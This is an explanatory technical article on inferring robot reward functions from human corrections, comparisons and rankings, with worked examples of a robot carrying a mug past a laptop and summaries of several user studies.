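# Learning rewards from human corrections, preferences and rankings, and the problem of large action spaces

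## How a human choice becomes evidence about a reward

Reward learning from human feedback is a family of methods for inferring what people want from how they respond to a machine's behavior. A person may push a robot's arm onto a better path, say which of two motions is better, or rank several motions from best to worst. An algorithm then looks for a reward function under which those responses make sense. A reward function is a rule that gives better behavior a higher score, and the machine acts to score well under it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes uses in robotics, games, image generation and the fine-tuning of large language models.

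Corrections, pairwise preferences and rankings differ in how much information a single response provides and how much effort it takes to give. These differences matter more as the number of behaviors available to the machine grows, because a person can judge only a few of them. The same mathematics applies to all three, treating each response as a choice among options and the choice as evidence about the reward the person has in mind.

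### Why people infer rewards instead of writing them

The obvious alternative is to write the reward by hand. This is the usual practice in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Even experts often do it badly on small problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to train the best agent they could in a simple gridworld, a simulated board on which the agent has to quench its thirst before it can eat. 53% wrote rewards whose optimal behavior differed significantly from what they intended, and 68% wrote rewards fitted too closely to one learning algorithm or its settings. Many had used the reward to grade each step separately, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over a whole run.

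Published reward functions have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine from research on self-driving cars. Seven scored a drive that crashes halfway to its destination higher than staying safely parked. Hardly anyone would agree with that ordering. The mistake is easy to spot, which fits Knox and colleagues' observation that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently but can sometimes easily say which of two is better.

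Language models now write many rewards, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that these typically far surpass human-written ones. People still have to decide what counts as good behavior. In tests with simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts, one that hopped along facing backward and one that rocked in place, earned comparable reward, so the fault lies in the benchmark's reward and not in a quirk of training. There were only two raters, both co-authors of the paper, though they almost always gave the lowest possible mark on the humanoid tasks.

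*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) draws a more general lesson from such failures. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so a machine should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a full definition of it. If a written reward is only evidence, other things people do can also be evidence of what they want.

### Trajectories, features and weights

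The example throughout is a robot arm that brings a cup of coffee down to a table while a person sits nearby. It comes from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021). In some of the paper's tasks, the arm carried the cup so high that it might break if it slipped. In others, the arm passed over the person's laptop.

The arm's state at each moment is, here, the positions and velocities of its joints, and its action is the torques it applies to them. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, such as one complete motion with the mug. The action space is the set of options the machine can choose from, which at a single moment are the commands available to its motors. When the choice is of a whole motion, the action space is the set of trajectories, which is far larger. Ten possible commands at each of twenty moments make 10²⁰ different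 sequences, and a real arm moves continuously, so nobody could list all its trajectories.

To compare so many motions, designers usually describe each one by a few features. A feature is a measured aspect of a trajectory. The mug example has two, height above the table and closeness to the laptop, and Losey and colleagues compute such features at every moment and add them up along the motion. Writing ξ for a trajectory and φ(ξ) for its list of features, a linear reward is

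r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ),

where the weights w say how much each feature counts and in which direction. The robot can measure the features. Only the person knows the weights.

Suppose that the true weights are (−1, −2), so that the person dislikes height and dislikes closeness to the laptop twice as much per unit. The units are arbitrary. The robot plans trajectory R, with features (3, 1), while another possible motion, trajectory H, has features (1, 1.2). Their rewards are

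r(R) = (−1)(3) + (−2)(1) = −5

r(H) = (−1)(1) + (−2)(1.2) = −3.4

H is therefore better by 1.6. It passes slightly closer to the laptop, but for the person, the benefit of staying much lower outweighs this. The minus signs don't matter, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward wouldn't change any comparison.

Linear rewards are popular for practical reasons. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend them as easier to compute with and interpret, and note that a designer can put any curves or thresholds into the features. But somebody must think of the right features first. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) criticizes linear rewards over hand-coded features as too limited to express what people want in some tasks. With the mug, a person might not care about height below some level but worry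 a great deal above it. A single weight on height can't capture that, although an extra feature for "height above the safe level" would.

### Feedback as a choice

To infer the weights from a person's push on the arm, the robot needs a model of how people respond. The most general one in common use comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options C, the choice set, made by someone who approximately maximizes reward. Sometimes the person sees the options, but often they exist only in the model, as things the person could have done but didn't.

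The reward scores only trajectories, but a human's options need not be trajectories. A spoken instruction such as "Do not go over the water" has no reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The instruction maps to the motions that comply with it. Pressing the off switch maps to whatever the robot had done up to that moment, followed by standing still, and leaving the switch alone maps to the motion the robot was going to carry out. Pressing the switch is then evidence that the first of these two trajectories has a higher reward than the second.

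People do not always pick the best option, so the model gives probabilities. When each option grounds to a single trajectory, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ_{c′∈C} exp(β · r(ψ(c′))).

The numerator grows exponentially with the reward of the chosen option, and the denominator sums the same quantity over every option in the choice set. In this model, called Boltzmann-rational choice, the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the probability of picking the best one approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential form. If all one knows is that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, this formula gives the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the one that adds the least further assumption.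 A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(H preferred to R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(H) − r(R)))).

The probability of a choice depends only on the difference in reward. In the mug example the difference is 1.6, so with β = 1 the person prefers H with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or about 0.83. The probability would be about 0.69 at β = 0.5 and about 0.96 at β = 2. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person cares more or answers more carefully.

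In practice, researchers often set β to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) used simulated gridworlds to compare this default with a value estimated from calibration, a preliminary stage in which the person gives feedback on rewards that the robot already knows. When the simulated person was very error-prone, the robot learned clearly better rewards with the estimated value. Guessing β too high did much more harm than guessing too low, and the mug example shows why. If the person picks R by mistake, that answer has probability 0.17 under the true weights when β is 1, but only about 0.0003 when β is 5. A robot that assumes β is 5 will almost rule out the true weights because of one mistake.

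### From a choice to a belief about the weights

The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each reward function before any feedback arrives. After the person chooses c, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r).

A reward function becomes more probable when it makes the observed choice more likely than other reward functions do. Suppose for simplicity that the robot considers only three sets of weights and thinks them equally probable: the true ones, (−1, −2); (−0.1, −2), for someone who hardly minds height; and (1, −2), for someone who likes the mug held high. The person says that H is better than R. With β = 1, that answer has probability 0.83 under the first set, 0.45 under the second and 0.08 under the third. Dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06. After one answer, the robot can nearly rule out that the person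 likes the mug held high, but it is still quite possible that they hardly mind height.

Real problems have too many candidate rewards for this sum, so researchers either approximate the update or skip the full distribution and look for the single reward function that makes all the recorded choices most likely. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the second approach as the prevalent way to learn from pairwise preferences, usually with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

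The limit of very large β gives a picture of what an answer does. A person who never errs and prefers H to R tells the robot that r(H) ≥ r(R), which for a linear reward means

w · (φ(H) − φ(R)) ≥ 0.

Each possible pair of weights can be plotted as a point. The points where the left side equals zero form a line through the origin, or a plane if there are more features, and the person's answer rules out every point on one side of it. In the mug example, the feature difference is (−2, 0.2), so the condition is −2w₁ + 0.2w₂ ≥ 0, or w₂ ≥ 10w₁. The true weights satisfy it, since −2 is greater than −10. The other two candidates fail it, so a robot that trusted the person completely would drop both.

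Each further answer adds another cut, and the remaining weights form a cone with its tip at the origin. Shi and Knox observe that only the direction of w matters here, because weights of (−2, −4) would produce the same answers as (−1, −2). A single cut leaves half of all directions. In the mug example, these include (−1, 2), the weights of someone who wants the coffee as near the laptop as possible. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that after one well-placed cut, the average of the remaining weights can point in exactly the right direction while the learner is still very uncertain.

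When β is finite, the line marks the weights under which both answers were equally likely, and probability shifts gradually from one side to the other, so the answer eliminates no weights. Both this soft version and the hard version, which does eliminate weights, are in current use. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) solves a linear program, a search for weights that satisfy a list of inequalities, when it assumes the answers contain no errors, and fits the Bradley–Terry model when it does not. The hard version is simple and fast, but contradictory answers can leave it with no weights, whereas the soft version tolerates an occasional mistake.

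### The options behind a comparison, a demonstration and a correction

Different forms of feedback use the same formula and differ mostly in the choice set. In a comparison, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one, so the set is explicit. A ranking of several trajectories is a series of such choices, each made from the trajectories not yet ranked.

In a demonstration, the person guides the arm through the whole task or performs the task themselves. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, so one demonstration is evidence that the chosen motion is at least about as good as every other. This can rule out many weights at once, but it requires the person to find a good motion in an enormous space without help. When chance affects the outcome of each movement, the person can't choose a trajectory in advance, so Ghosal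 and colleagues model a demonstration as a series of choices among actions.

A correction changes a motion the robot is already making. The options are the pushes the person could have given at that moment. The grounding function turns each push into a trajectory by bending the robot's planned path smoothly through the point it is pushed to, keeping both ends fixed. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which applies the same formalism to six kinds of feedback, instead lets a correction turn the robot's trajectory into any other.

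Jeon and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a small gridworld in which a robot must reach a goal near a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal showed that walking on the rug is bad but revealed nothing about the goal. A demonstration also showed that the goal is good, because the person could have shown paths that never reach it. A correction taught the robot only about the rug, because every path that a push could produce still ended at the goal.

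The mug example shows the same effect. Suppose a push could also have produced a third trajectory, M, with features (2, 0.5) and a reward of −3. If the robot assumes the choice set is R, H and M, the probability that the person picks H falls from 0.83 to 0.37, and a push toward H counts as evidence that the person prefers H to M as well as to R. If the person never considered M, the robot has learned something false, because M is better than H under the true weights.

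The robot can read a correction more cautiously, assuming only that the person's trajectory H is better than its own planned trajectory R. The choice set then contains only R and H, and the correction gives the same inequality as a comparison between them. The difference is that the person supplied H, so the robot did not have to find it.

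## The case for corrections: learning from a trajectory that a person has changed

Researchers who favor corrections argue that people can improve a motion they could not have demonstrated well from scratch. They also argue that when someone pushes a robot's arm, the push is evidence about what the robot should be doing, and that a robot that merely recovers from the push ignores that evidence.

### Improving a motion instead of demonstrating one

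Demonstrating a motion is hard on a robot arm with many joints, as Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) argue in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*. The person has to decide where the gripper goes and how every joint bends at each moment, while keeping the whole motion smooth. It is much easier to notice that the arm is carrying a knife too close to some flowers and move it away at that point. Jain and colleagues compare this to web search, where few people could name the best pages for a query but anyone can click on a result that looks better than the one above it.

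Their method is based on coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. A system proposes something, and a person responds with something better, though not necessarily the best possible. Suppose a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The order B, D, A, C would probably have suited that user better, though some other list might have been better still.

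Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this assumption on recorded Google searches by 16 students. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list and scored both lists using the judgments of five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the rest were ties because the student clicked nothing or only the first result. The clicks remained a good guide even for students who were shown Google's top ten results in reverse order.

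Corrections to a machine translation fit the same pattern. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) begins a theoretical analysis of how language models can learn from users' edits.

### The Trajectory Preference Perceptron

Jain and colleagues brought coactive learning to Baxter, a two-armed robot, at a simulated grocery checkout.

 

Their algorithm, the Trajectory Preference Perceptron, repeats three steps:

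1. The robot receives a task together with its context, meaning the objects and surroundings. A planner generates a sample of trajectories, and the robot ranks them by its current estimate of the reward.
2. The person either accepts the top trajectory or supplies a better one. They can re-rank, which means watching the trajectories in order and clicking on the first that beats the top one. Or they can take hold of the arm, in a mode that makes it feel weightless, and move a waypoint, an intermediate position on the path.
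3. The robot updates its weights and returns to the first step.

If R is the trajectory the robot planned and H is the one the person supplied, the update is

w ← w + φ(H) − φ(R).

When the corrected trajectory (H) has more of a feature than the original (R), the algorithm raises that feature's weight, and when it has less, the algorithm lowers it. The perceptron, an old and simple learning algorithm, adjusts its weights the same way after each mistake. This version needs only a better answer than its own, not the right answer that the standard perceptron requires every time.

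Re-ranking is a kind of comparison, since the person picks from motions the robot already has. The person adds a new motion only by moving the arm. The same update works for both because both give the robot a trajectory that the person prefers to its plan.

### How good a correction has to be

Corrections vary in quality, so Shivaswamy and Joachims measure how much of the possible improvement each one achieves. Let B be the best trajectory available and r the person's true reward. A correction is α-informative if

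r(H) − r(R) ≥ α · (r(B) − r(R)) − ε,

where α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and ε is a shortfall that allows for poor corrections. In the mug example, R has a reward of −5 and H has −3.4. Suppose that the best possible motion has −1. The person could have gained 4 and gained 1.6, so the correction is α-informative with α = 0.4 and no shortfall. Nobody has to know α to run the algorithm. It appears only in the analysis, and the condition has to hold only on average over the person's possible responses.

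Regret is the reward lost by acting on what the robot has learned so far instead of acting optimally. After T rounds, the average regret per round is at most

2C‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1 / (αT)) · Σ εₜ,

where C is the greatest possible length of a feature list, treated as a vector, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weights. The first term is of order 1/(α√T), and the second is the average shortfall divided by α.

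The proof starts from the robot's update, which adds φ(H) − φ(R) to its weights in each round. R had the highest score under the current weights, so the dot product of this addition with those weights is never positive, which keeps the length of the weights to at most 2C√T after T rounds. The dot product of the learned and true weights grows in each round by r(H) − r(R), the real improvement. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the improvements sum to at most 2C√T · ‖w\*‖. Each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus the shortfall. Dividing by α and by T gives the bound.

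This bound does not include the number of possible trajectories, so a robot that chooses among 10²⁰ motions has the same guarantee as one that chooses among ten, provided that the features and the quality of the corrections are the same. However, a larger space may contain a better motion than the previous best, which lowers the quality α of the same correction. If more freedom of movement made a reward of 0 possible, the same push on the mug would recover 1.6 out of 5, and α would fall to 0.32.

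The rate is also slow. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds, and a person whose corrections recover half as much also needs four times as many rounds to reach the same bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no coactive algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even with perfect feedback. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) gets the same rate by deriving the update as a gradient step on a convex loss. More corrections won't shrink the second term if they keep falling short by the same amount.

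The guarantee also requires R to score at least as high as H under the current weights. Re-ranking ensures this, since both trajectories come from one ranked list. But when a person moves a waypoint by hand, the new trajectory may be one that the planner never sampled and that already scores higher than R. In that case the guarantee does not strictly apply.

### Results at the checkout and in the home

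Jain and colleagues tested the method on 16 checkout tasks, such as moving a box of cornflakes, keeping an egg carton upright and close to a surface, and carrying a knife past a person. An expert rated 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings only to evaluate the algorithms. Their metric, nDCG@1, is the rating of an algorithm's top-ranked trajectory divided by the best available rating, so a perfect score is 1.

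The main competing method was an online version of maximum margin planning, which looks for weights under which an expert's demonstration scores higher than every other trajectory by a margin. It received the same kind of feedback but treated each correction as the best possible trajectory. This leads to a contradiction if a person lowers the mug a little today and a little more tomorrow, because the two paths can't both be the best. A learner would have the same problem with edited text, the subject of *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, if it treated every edited draft as perfect.

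A longer account, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), added 35 household tasks on a second robot, the PR2, with 2,100 more rated trajectories. The scores below are for algorithms that began with no training, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Preference Perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |
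| Maximum margin planning, treating feedback as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Planner with hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Planner with no preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The household gap came mostly from tasks that involved the surroundings or people. On tasks mainly about the object in the robot's hand, maximum margin planning scored 0.83, not far below the perceptron's 0.93. Jain and colleagues had to adapt maximum margin planning because it normally requires true demonstrations, but they tuned one of its settings in hindsight to its advantage. The hand-coded planner did poorly partly because some preferences, such as not moving heavy things over fragile ones, are hard to specify.

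However, the corrections only had to set the perceptron's weights, because its designers supplied the features. They provided 75 features of the arm's posture, the object's movement and its distance from nearby surfaces, along with others built from labels such as "fragile", "sharp" and "liquid". Learning also depended on the quality of the corrections, and was slower when people chose the best of five random trajectories than when they chose from the robot's own top five.

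Five people who had not worked on the project then trained Baxter on ten tasks each until they were satisfied. For each task, they took an average of 5.5 minutes and gave about five pieces of feedback, roughly three re-rankings and two movements of the arm. They mostly re-ranked on easy tasks and relied more on moving the arm as the tasks grew harder, because it let them fix a bad waypoint precisely. Jain and colleagues had expected moving the arm to be useful when every trajectory on the list is bad, since re-ranking can't fix that.

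Five users are too few to say much about people in general, and they rated their own finished trajectories at only 3.8 out of 5 on average. How easy it was to correct a trajectory also depended on the hardware. The PR2 had no weightless mode, so its users moved waypoints on a screen. They found this harder, and they had to know the software already.

### A push as information about the goal

Jain's users corrected a proposed motion and then looked at the next proposal. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) wanted the robot to learn while it was still moving. The mug example comes from their work.

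Robots have traditionally treated a push on the arm as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method, the arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes and goes back when they let go. This is safe, but a person who wants the robot to carry a mug lower has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that the planned path was optimal under the robot's reward, so if a person has to intervene, that reward must be wrong. The robot should therefore change its reward and finish the task under the new one.

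Instead of learning a reward from the correction, the robot could keep only the bent path. Losey and colleagues compared the two responses in a simulation where the person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. The robot that learned a reward followed the desired path by itself after four corrections, while the one that only bent its path needed more. A reward also applies to parts of the task that the person hasn't corrected. If someone pushes the mug closer to one table, the robot will also pass closer to a second table.

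### From a force to new weights

In the full version of the problem, the robot cannot observe the true weights directly, and each force the person applies is evidence about them. A force is more probable the more reward it would lead to if the robot acted optimally from then on. An ideal robot would choose its movements both to do the task and to learn what the person wants. No known method can compute those movements for a real arm in the fraction of a second available, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify the problem in several steps.

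The first simplification is to have the robot plan as though it will know the true weights at the next moment. This separates planning from learning, but it also means the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. The second is to keep one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every candidate. A robot with a single estimate can't distinguish a weight that many corrections support from one that is still a guess.

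The next step turns the force into a whole trajectory by bending the plan:

H = R + μA⁻¹U.

Here, U holds the force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other moments, μ sets how far the path bends, and A⁻¹ spreads the change smoothly over neighboring points. The robot treats H as the trajectory the person intended. Working with trajectories avoids computing the best response to every future situation. But the person touched the arm at only one point, so the rest of H is a guess. The method also can't handle preferences about timing.

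The probability of H then follows the Boltzmann-rational model, with a penalty for effort:

P(H | R, w) ∝ exp(w · φ(H) − λ‖H − R‖²).

The model's denominator would be a total over every trajectory the person could have intended, which is impossible to compute. Bajcsy and colleagues use Laplace's method, which approximates the total from its behavior near R, and obtain

P(H | R, w) ≈ exp(w · (φ(H) − φ(R)) − λ‖H − R‖²).

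Only two trajectories are left, so the robot learns nothing from the person passing over all the others. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this expression also never levels off. Larger weights in the right direction always make the correction look more probable, even when they already account for it. A prior centered on the robot's starting weights keeps the learned weights from growing without limit.

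If each correction is independent of the others once the weights are given, the most probable weights are

w\_new = w + α(φ(H) − φ(R)).

Bajcsy and colleagues write θ for the weights and α for the step size, which is unrelated to the α in α-informative feedback. With a step size of 1, this is the perceptron update, though it is derived differently. The independence assumption ignores any connection between successive pushes, as when someone needs two pushes to make one change. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) accounts for these connections.

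Losey and colleagues estimated how much some of these shortcuts reduce performance by comparing the update, in simulation, with a fuller solution that kept a probability for each candidate weight. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalized regret was 0.62 with the update and 0.55 with the fuller solution. The difference is small, but the test was easy, with only one unknown weight, for which the fuller solution considered just two possible values. Neither robot explored, so the comparison does not measure the effect of giving up exploration.

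### The update applied to the mug

Suppose the robot starts with weights of (0, −2). It already avoids the laptop correctly but is indifferent to height. Its plan R has features (3, 1), and the person pushes the arm down to H, with features (1, 1.2). With a step size of 0.5, the update is

w\_new = (0, −2) + 0.5 · ((1, 1.2) − (3, 1)) = (0, −2) + (−1, 0.1) = (−1, −1.9).

Before the push, the robot scored R at −2 and H at −2.4, so it preferred its own plan. Now it scores R at −4.9 and H at −3.28. One push has taught it to penalize height, and its new weights are very close to the true weights of (−1, −2).

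The laptop weight was already right at −2, but the update weakened it to −1.9. The person only wanted the mug lower, but the push also brought it slightly closer to the laptop, and the robot treated that as intentional. The error is small but can build up, because the robot updates at every time step during the push. A second update with the same feature difference would give (−2, −1.8). The robot would then give height more weight than the laptop, although the person cares twice as much about the laptop.

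When a person corrects a robot's trajectory, it is hard to avoid changing things they didn't mean to change. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, write that corrections are quick and well suited to preferences about motion, but that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture, its distance from the table's edge and the length of its path. Several methods are designed to keep these unintended changes from distorting the learned reward, for instance by updating only one weight at a time.

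### Ten people and a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. In each task, a seven-jointed arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: it tilted the cup, held it too high or passed over a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used impedance control and returned to its original path. The researchers chose the goal, showed participants the desired motion and asked them to achieve it while intervening as little as possible.

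With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot's motion came closer to the goal. All three differences had p-values below 0.0001. The participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort from me | 1.25 | 5.10 |
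| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row was not significant, nor was the difference on a separate question about whether the robot's responses were surprising. People could tell that the robot had learned something but could not predict what it would do next. One participant remarked that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

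The study gives good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes instead of ignoring them. It gives weaker evidence that corrections are better than other kinds of feedback, because the comparison robot didn't learn at all. The tasks also favored the method, since each had only one unknown weight and a push couldn't disturb a second one, as it does in the mug example.

### What the timing of a correction adds

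Neither update takes into account when the person stepped in. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. Like Jain and colleagues, they assumed only that a corrected motion was better than the one it replaced. They then tested whether a function learned from these preferences could identify where the person wanted the object to go.

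A neural network learned much more accurately from comparing the two motions at 30 matching points than from comparing them once as a whole. Its error, measured as the divergence from the correct answer, was 0.07 with the detailed comparisons and 0.70 with the single one. A linear function had an error of 1.57 even with the detailed comparisons, which suggests that the linear rewards in the earlier work may miss much of the information in corrections.

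Wang and Fitzgerald also assumed that the robot's behavior looks worse and worse to a person until they intervene. A function trained on this assumption predicted the time left before a correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for one trained only on what happened after the correction. Combining the two sources worked well for both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. No robot has yet acted on these functions, so we don't know whether they would reduce the number of corrections people make.

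The timing of a correction can also mislead a robot. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that timing helped a robot infer the goal from the first moments of a correction, but added little once the robot knew where the person had let go. They also cite their earlier finding that people step in sooner when a robot seems more competent, and sometimes correct it when nothing is wrong. A robot that takes every push as proof of a faulty reward would change weights that were already right after such an unnecessary correction.

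## What a correction leaves ambiguous, and how the methods respond

The basic correction update treats every difference between the robot's trajectory R and the person's trajectory H as something the person wanted. But people move parts of the motion they meant to leave alone, push too far, or react to something the robot has no feature for. Sometimes a push makes sense only as the first part of a longer correction. Researchers have addressed each of these problems by adding an assumption about how people correct robots, which can do harm when it is wrong.

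### Changing one weight at a time

The push that lowered the mug also weakened the robot's weight on the laptop feature, even though that weight had been correct. Bajcsy, Losey and two colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, and Losey and colleagues later described it in full. The robot assumes that the person is trying to change only one feature at any moment, and it updates only that feature's weight.

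To find the right feature, the robot would ideally work out how its best trajectory would change if each weight changed a little, and pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long to compute while someone is pushing, so the robot treats each weight as mainly affecting its own feature, and updates the weight of the feature that the push changed most.

The push changed the mug's features by (−2, 0.2). Height changed the most, so with a step size of 0.5 the update is

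w\_new = (0, −2) + 0.5 · (−2, 0) = (−1, −2).

These are the true weights, whereas the basic update gave (−1, −1.9). But which weight the rule updates depends on the units. If the designers had measured closeness to the laptop in units one-twentieth the size, the same drift would count as 4 rather than 0.2, and the robot would update the laptop weight instead. Losey and colleagues scale all features to the same sensitivity to avoid this.

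In their simulations, the one-weight update helped only when the person was imprecise. A simulated person who tended to pull the cup toward their own body had to correct the robot at 5.2 time steps on average with the basic update and 3.6 with the one-weight update. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two updates performed identically.

Twelve people from the Berkeley community then corrected a real arm. In one task it carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, the one-weight update brought the robot significantly closer to the true reward. When only the height weight was wrong, the update made the cup's angle more accurate but its height less accurate. This may be because the robot ignored the change in height whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

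In both tasks, the robot that updated one weight at a time changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported having fewer mistakes to undo. But they did not push for less time or with less force, and the regret of the motions the arm made did not differ significantly overall. The researchers had told participants which update the robot was using and how the two differed, which may have influenced the ratings.

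### Using the direction of a push but not its size

Updating one weight does not help if the person pushes too far. Suppose someone wants the mug carried 10 cm above the table and the robot carries it at 12 cm. Any downward push of less than 4 cm improves the motion, but a 5 cm push leaves the mug at 7 cm, which is further from the ideal. A robot that assumes H is better than R will take that push as evidence that 7 cm is better than 12 cm. Once the robot carries the mug at 11 cm, the limit falls to 2 cm, so people have to be more careful as the robot improves.

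Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, use only the direction of the push. They assume that a small enough change in that direction would improve the motion:

a · ∇r(R) > 0,

where a is the person's change to the robot's commands and ∇r(R) is the gradient, the direction in which changing those commands raises the true reward fastest. The condition holds for every correction within 90 degrees of the gradient. That is half of all possible corrections, and it stays half however close the robot gets to the ideal. In the example, any downward push is valid while the mug is above 10 cm.

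Because the reward is linear in the weights, each correction gives a linear inequality that cuts away some of the possible weights, much as an error-free comparison does. The robot planned R to be optimal under its current guess, so under that guess the gradient is zero and the cut passes exactly through the guess. If the guess were near the edge of the remaining region, a cut might remove very little. The robot therefore places each new guess at the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With n weights, every cut then removes at least 1/n of the volume, and after k corrections the remaining volume is at most

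(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

of what it was at the start.

In the mug example, which has two weights, each correction would at least halve the region. For a simulated pendulum with four weights, the formula guarantees the robot reaches Jin and colleagues' stopping threshold within 55 corrections. With 75 weights, fewer than Jain and colleagues gave their checkout robot, the limit would be about 22,000 for the same range and threshold. This is a worst case, but it shows how heavily the guarantee depends on having few features. A region can also be small in volume but long in one direction, so some weights may remain uncertain.

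The older coactive guarantee limits the reward the robot loses, but not the error in its weights. In two of three pendulum simulations, the basic update settled on the wrong weights but still produced the right motion, while the cutting method found the true weights. Wrong weights that produce the right motion don't matter if the robot only ever does one task, but they could produce the wrong motion in another.

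Seventeen volunteers from Purdue's engineering college tried both methods in two simulated games. In one, they had to teach a robot arm to get past an obstacle, and in the other, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to fly through a gate. Neither robot had the location of its obstacle or gate. Participants corrected the robots with a keyboard, and the basic method treated a longer key press as a larger correction.

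| Measure | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People needed so few corrections because a round ended as soon as the motion was good enough, usually well before the weights had settled. After practicing in the game, a newcomer to the method also used three corrections to teach a real quadrotor to fly through a gate.

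However, holding down a key is an awkward way to indicate the size of a correction. Someone with a hand on a robot's arm can feel how far it has moved, so the advantage may be smaller for physical pushes. The cuts are also permanent, so a single push in the wrong direction can rule out the true weights. Jin and colleagues let the robot average several corrections before each cut, so that only the average has to point the right way. This protects against random slips but not against a mistake that someone makes consistently.

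### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

Both methods assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose the robot measures height above the table but not distance from people, and someone pushes the arm away because it is too close to them. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot will mistakenly learn to keep it low.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, detect such cases by checking how efficient the push was. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down, so a push that goes mostly sideways probably had another purpose. The robot computes u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

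β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. This is an estimate of β, the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann-rational model, but the robot makes a new one for each push. A low value means that the features it knows about explain the push badly.

For example, suppose a person pushes the robot in two dimensions and only the downward part of the push affects height. The formula gives 2 / (2 × 0.04) = 25 for a push of 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways, and 2 / (2 × 9), or about 0.11, for a push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways. The robot converts this number into a probability that the push was meant to correct a feature in its model, based on example pushes that were and weren't. It learns less from the push when this probability is lower, and leaves its weights unchanged when it is zero.

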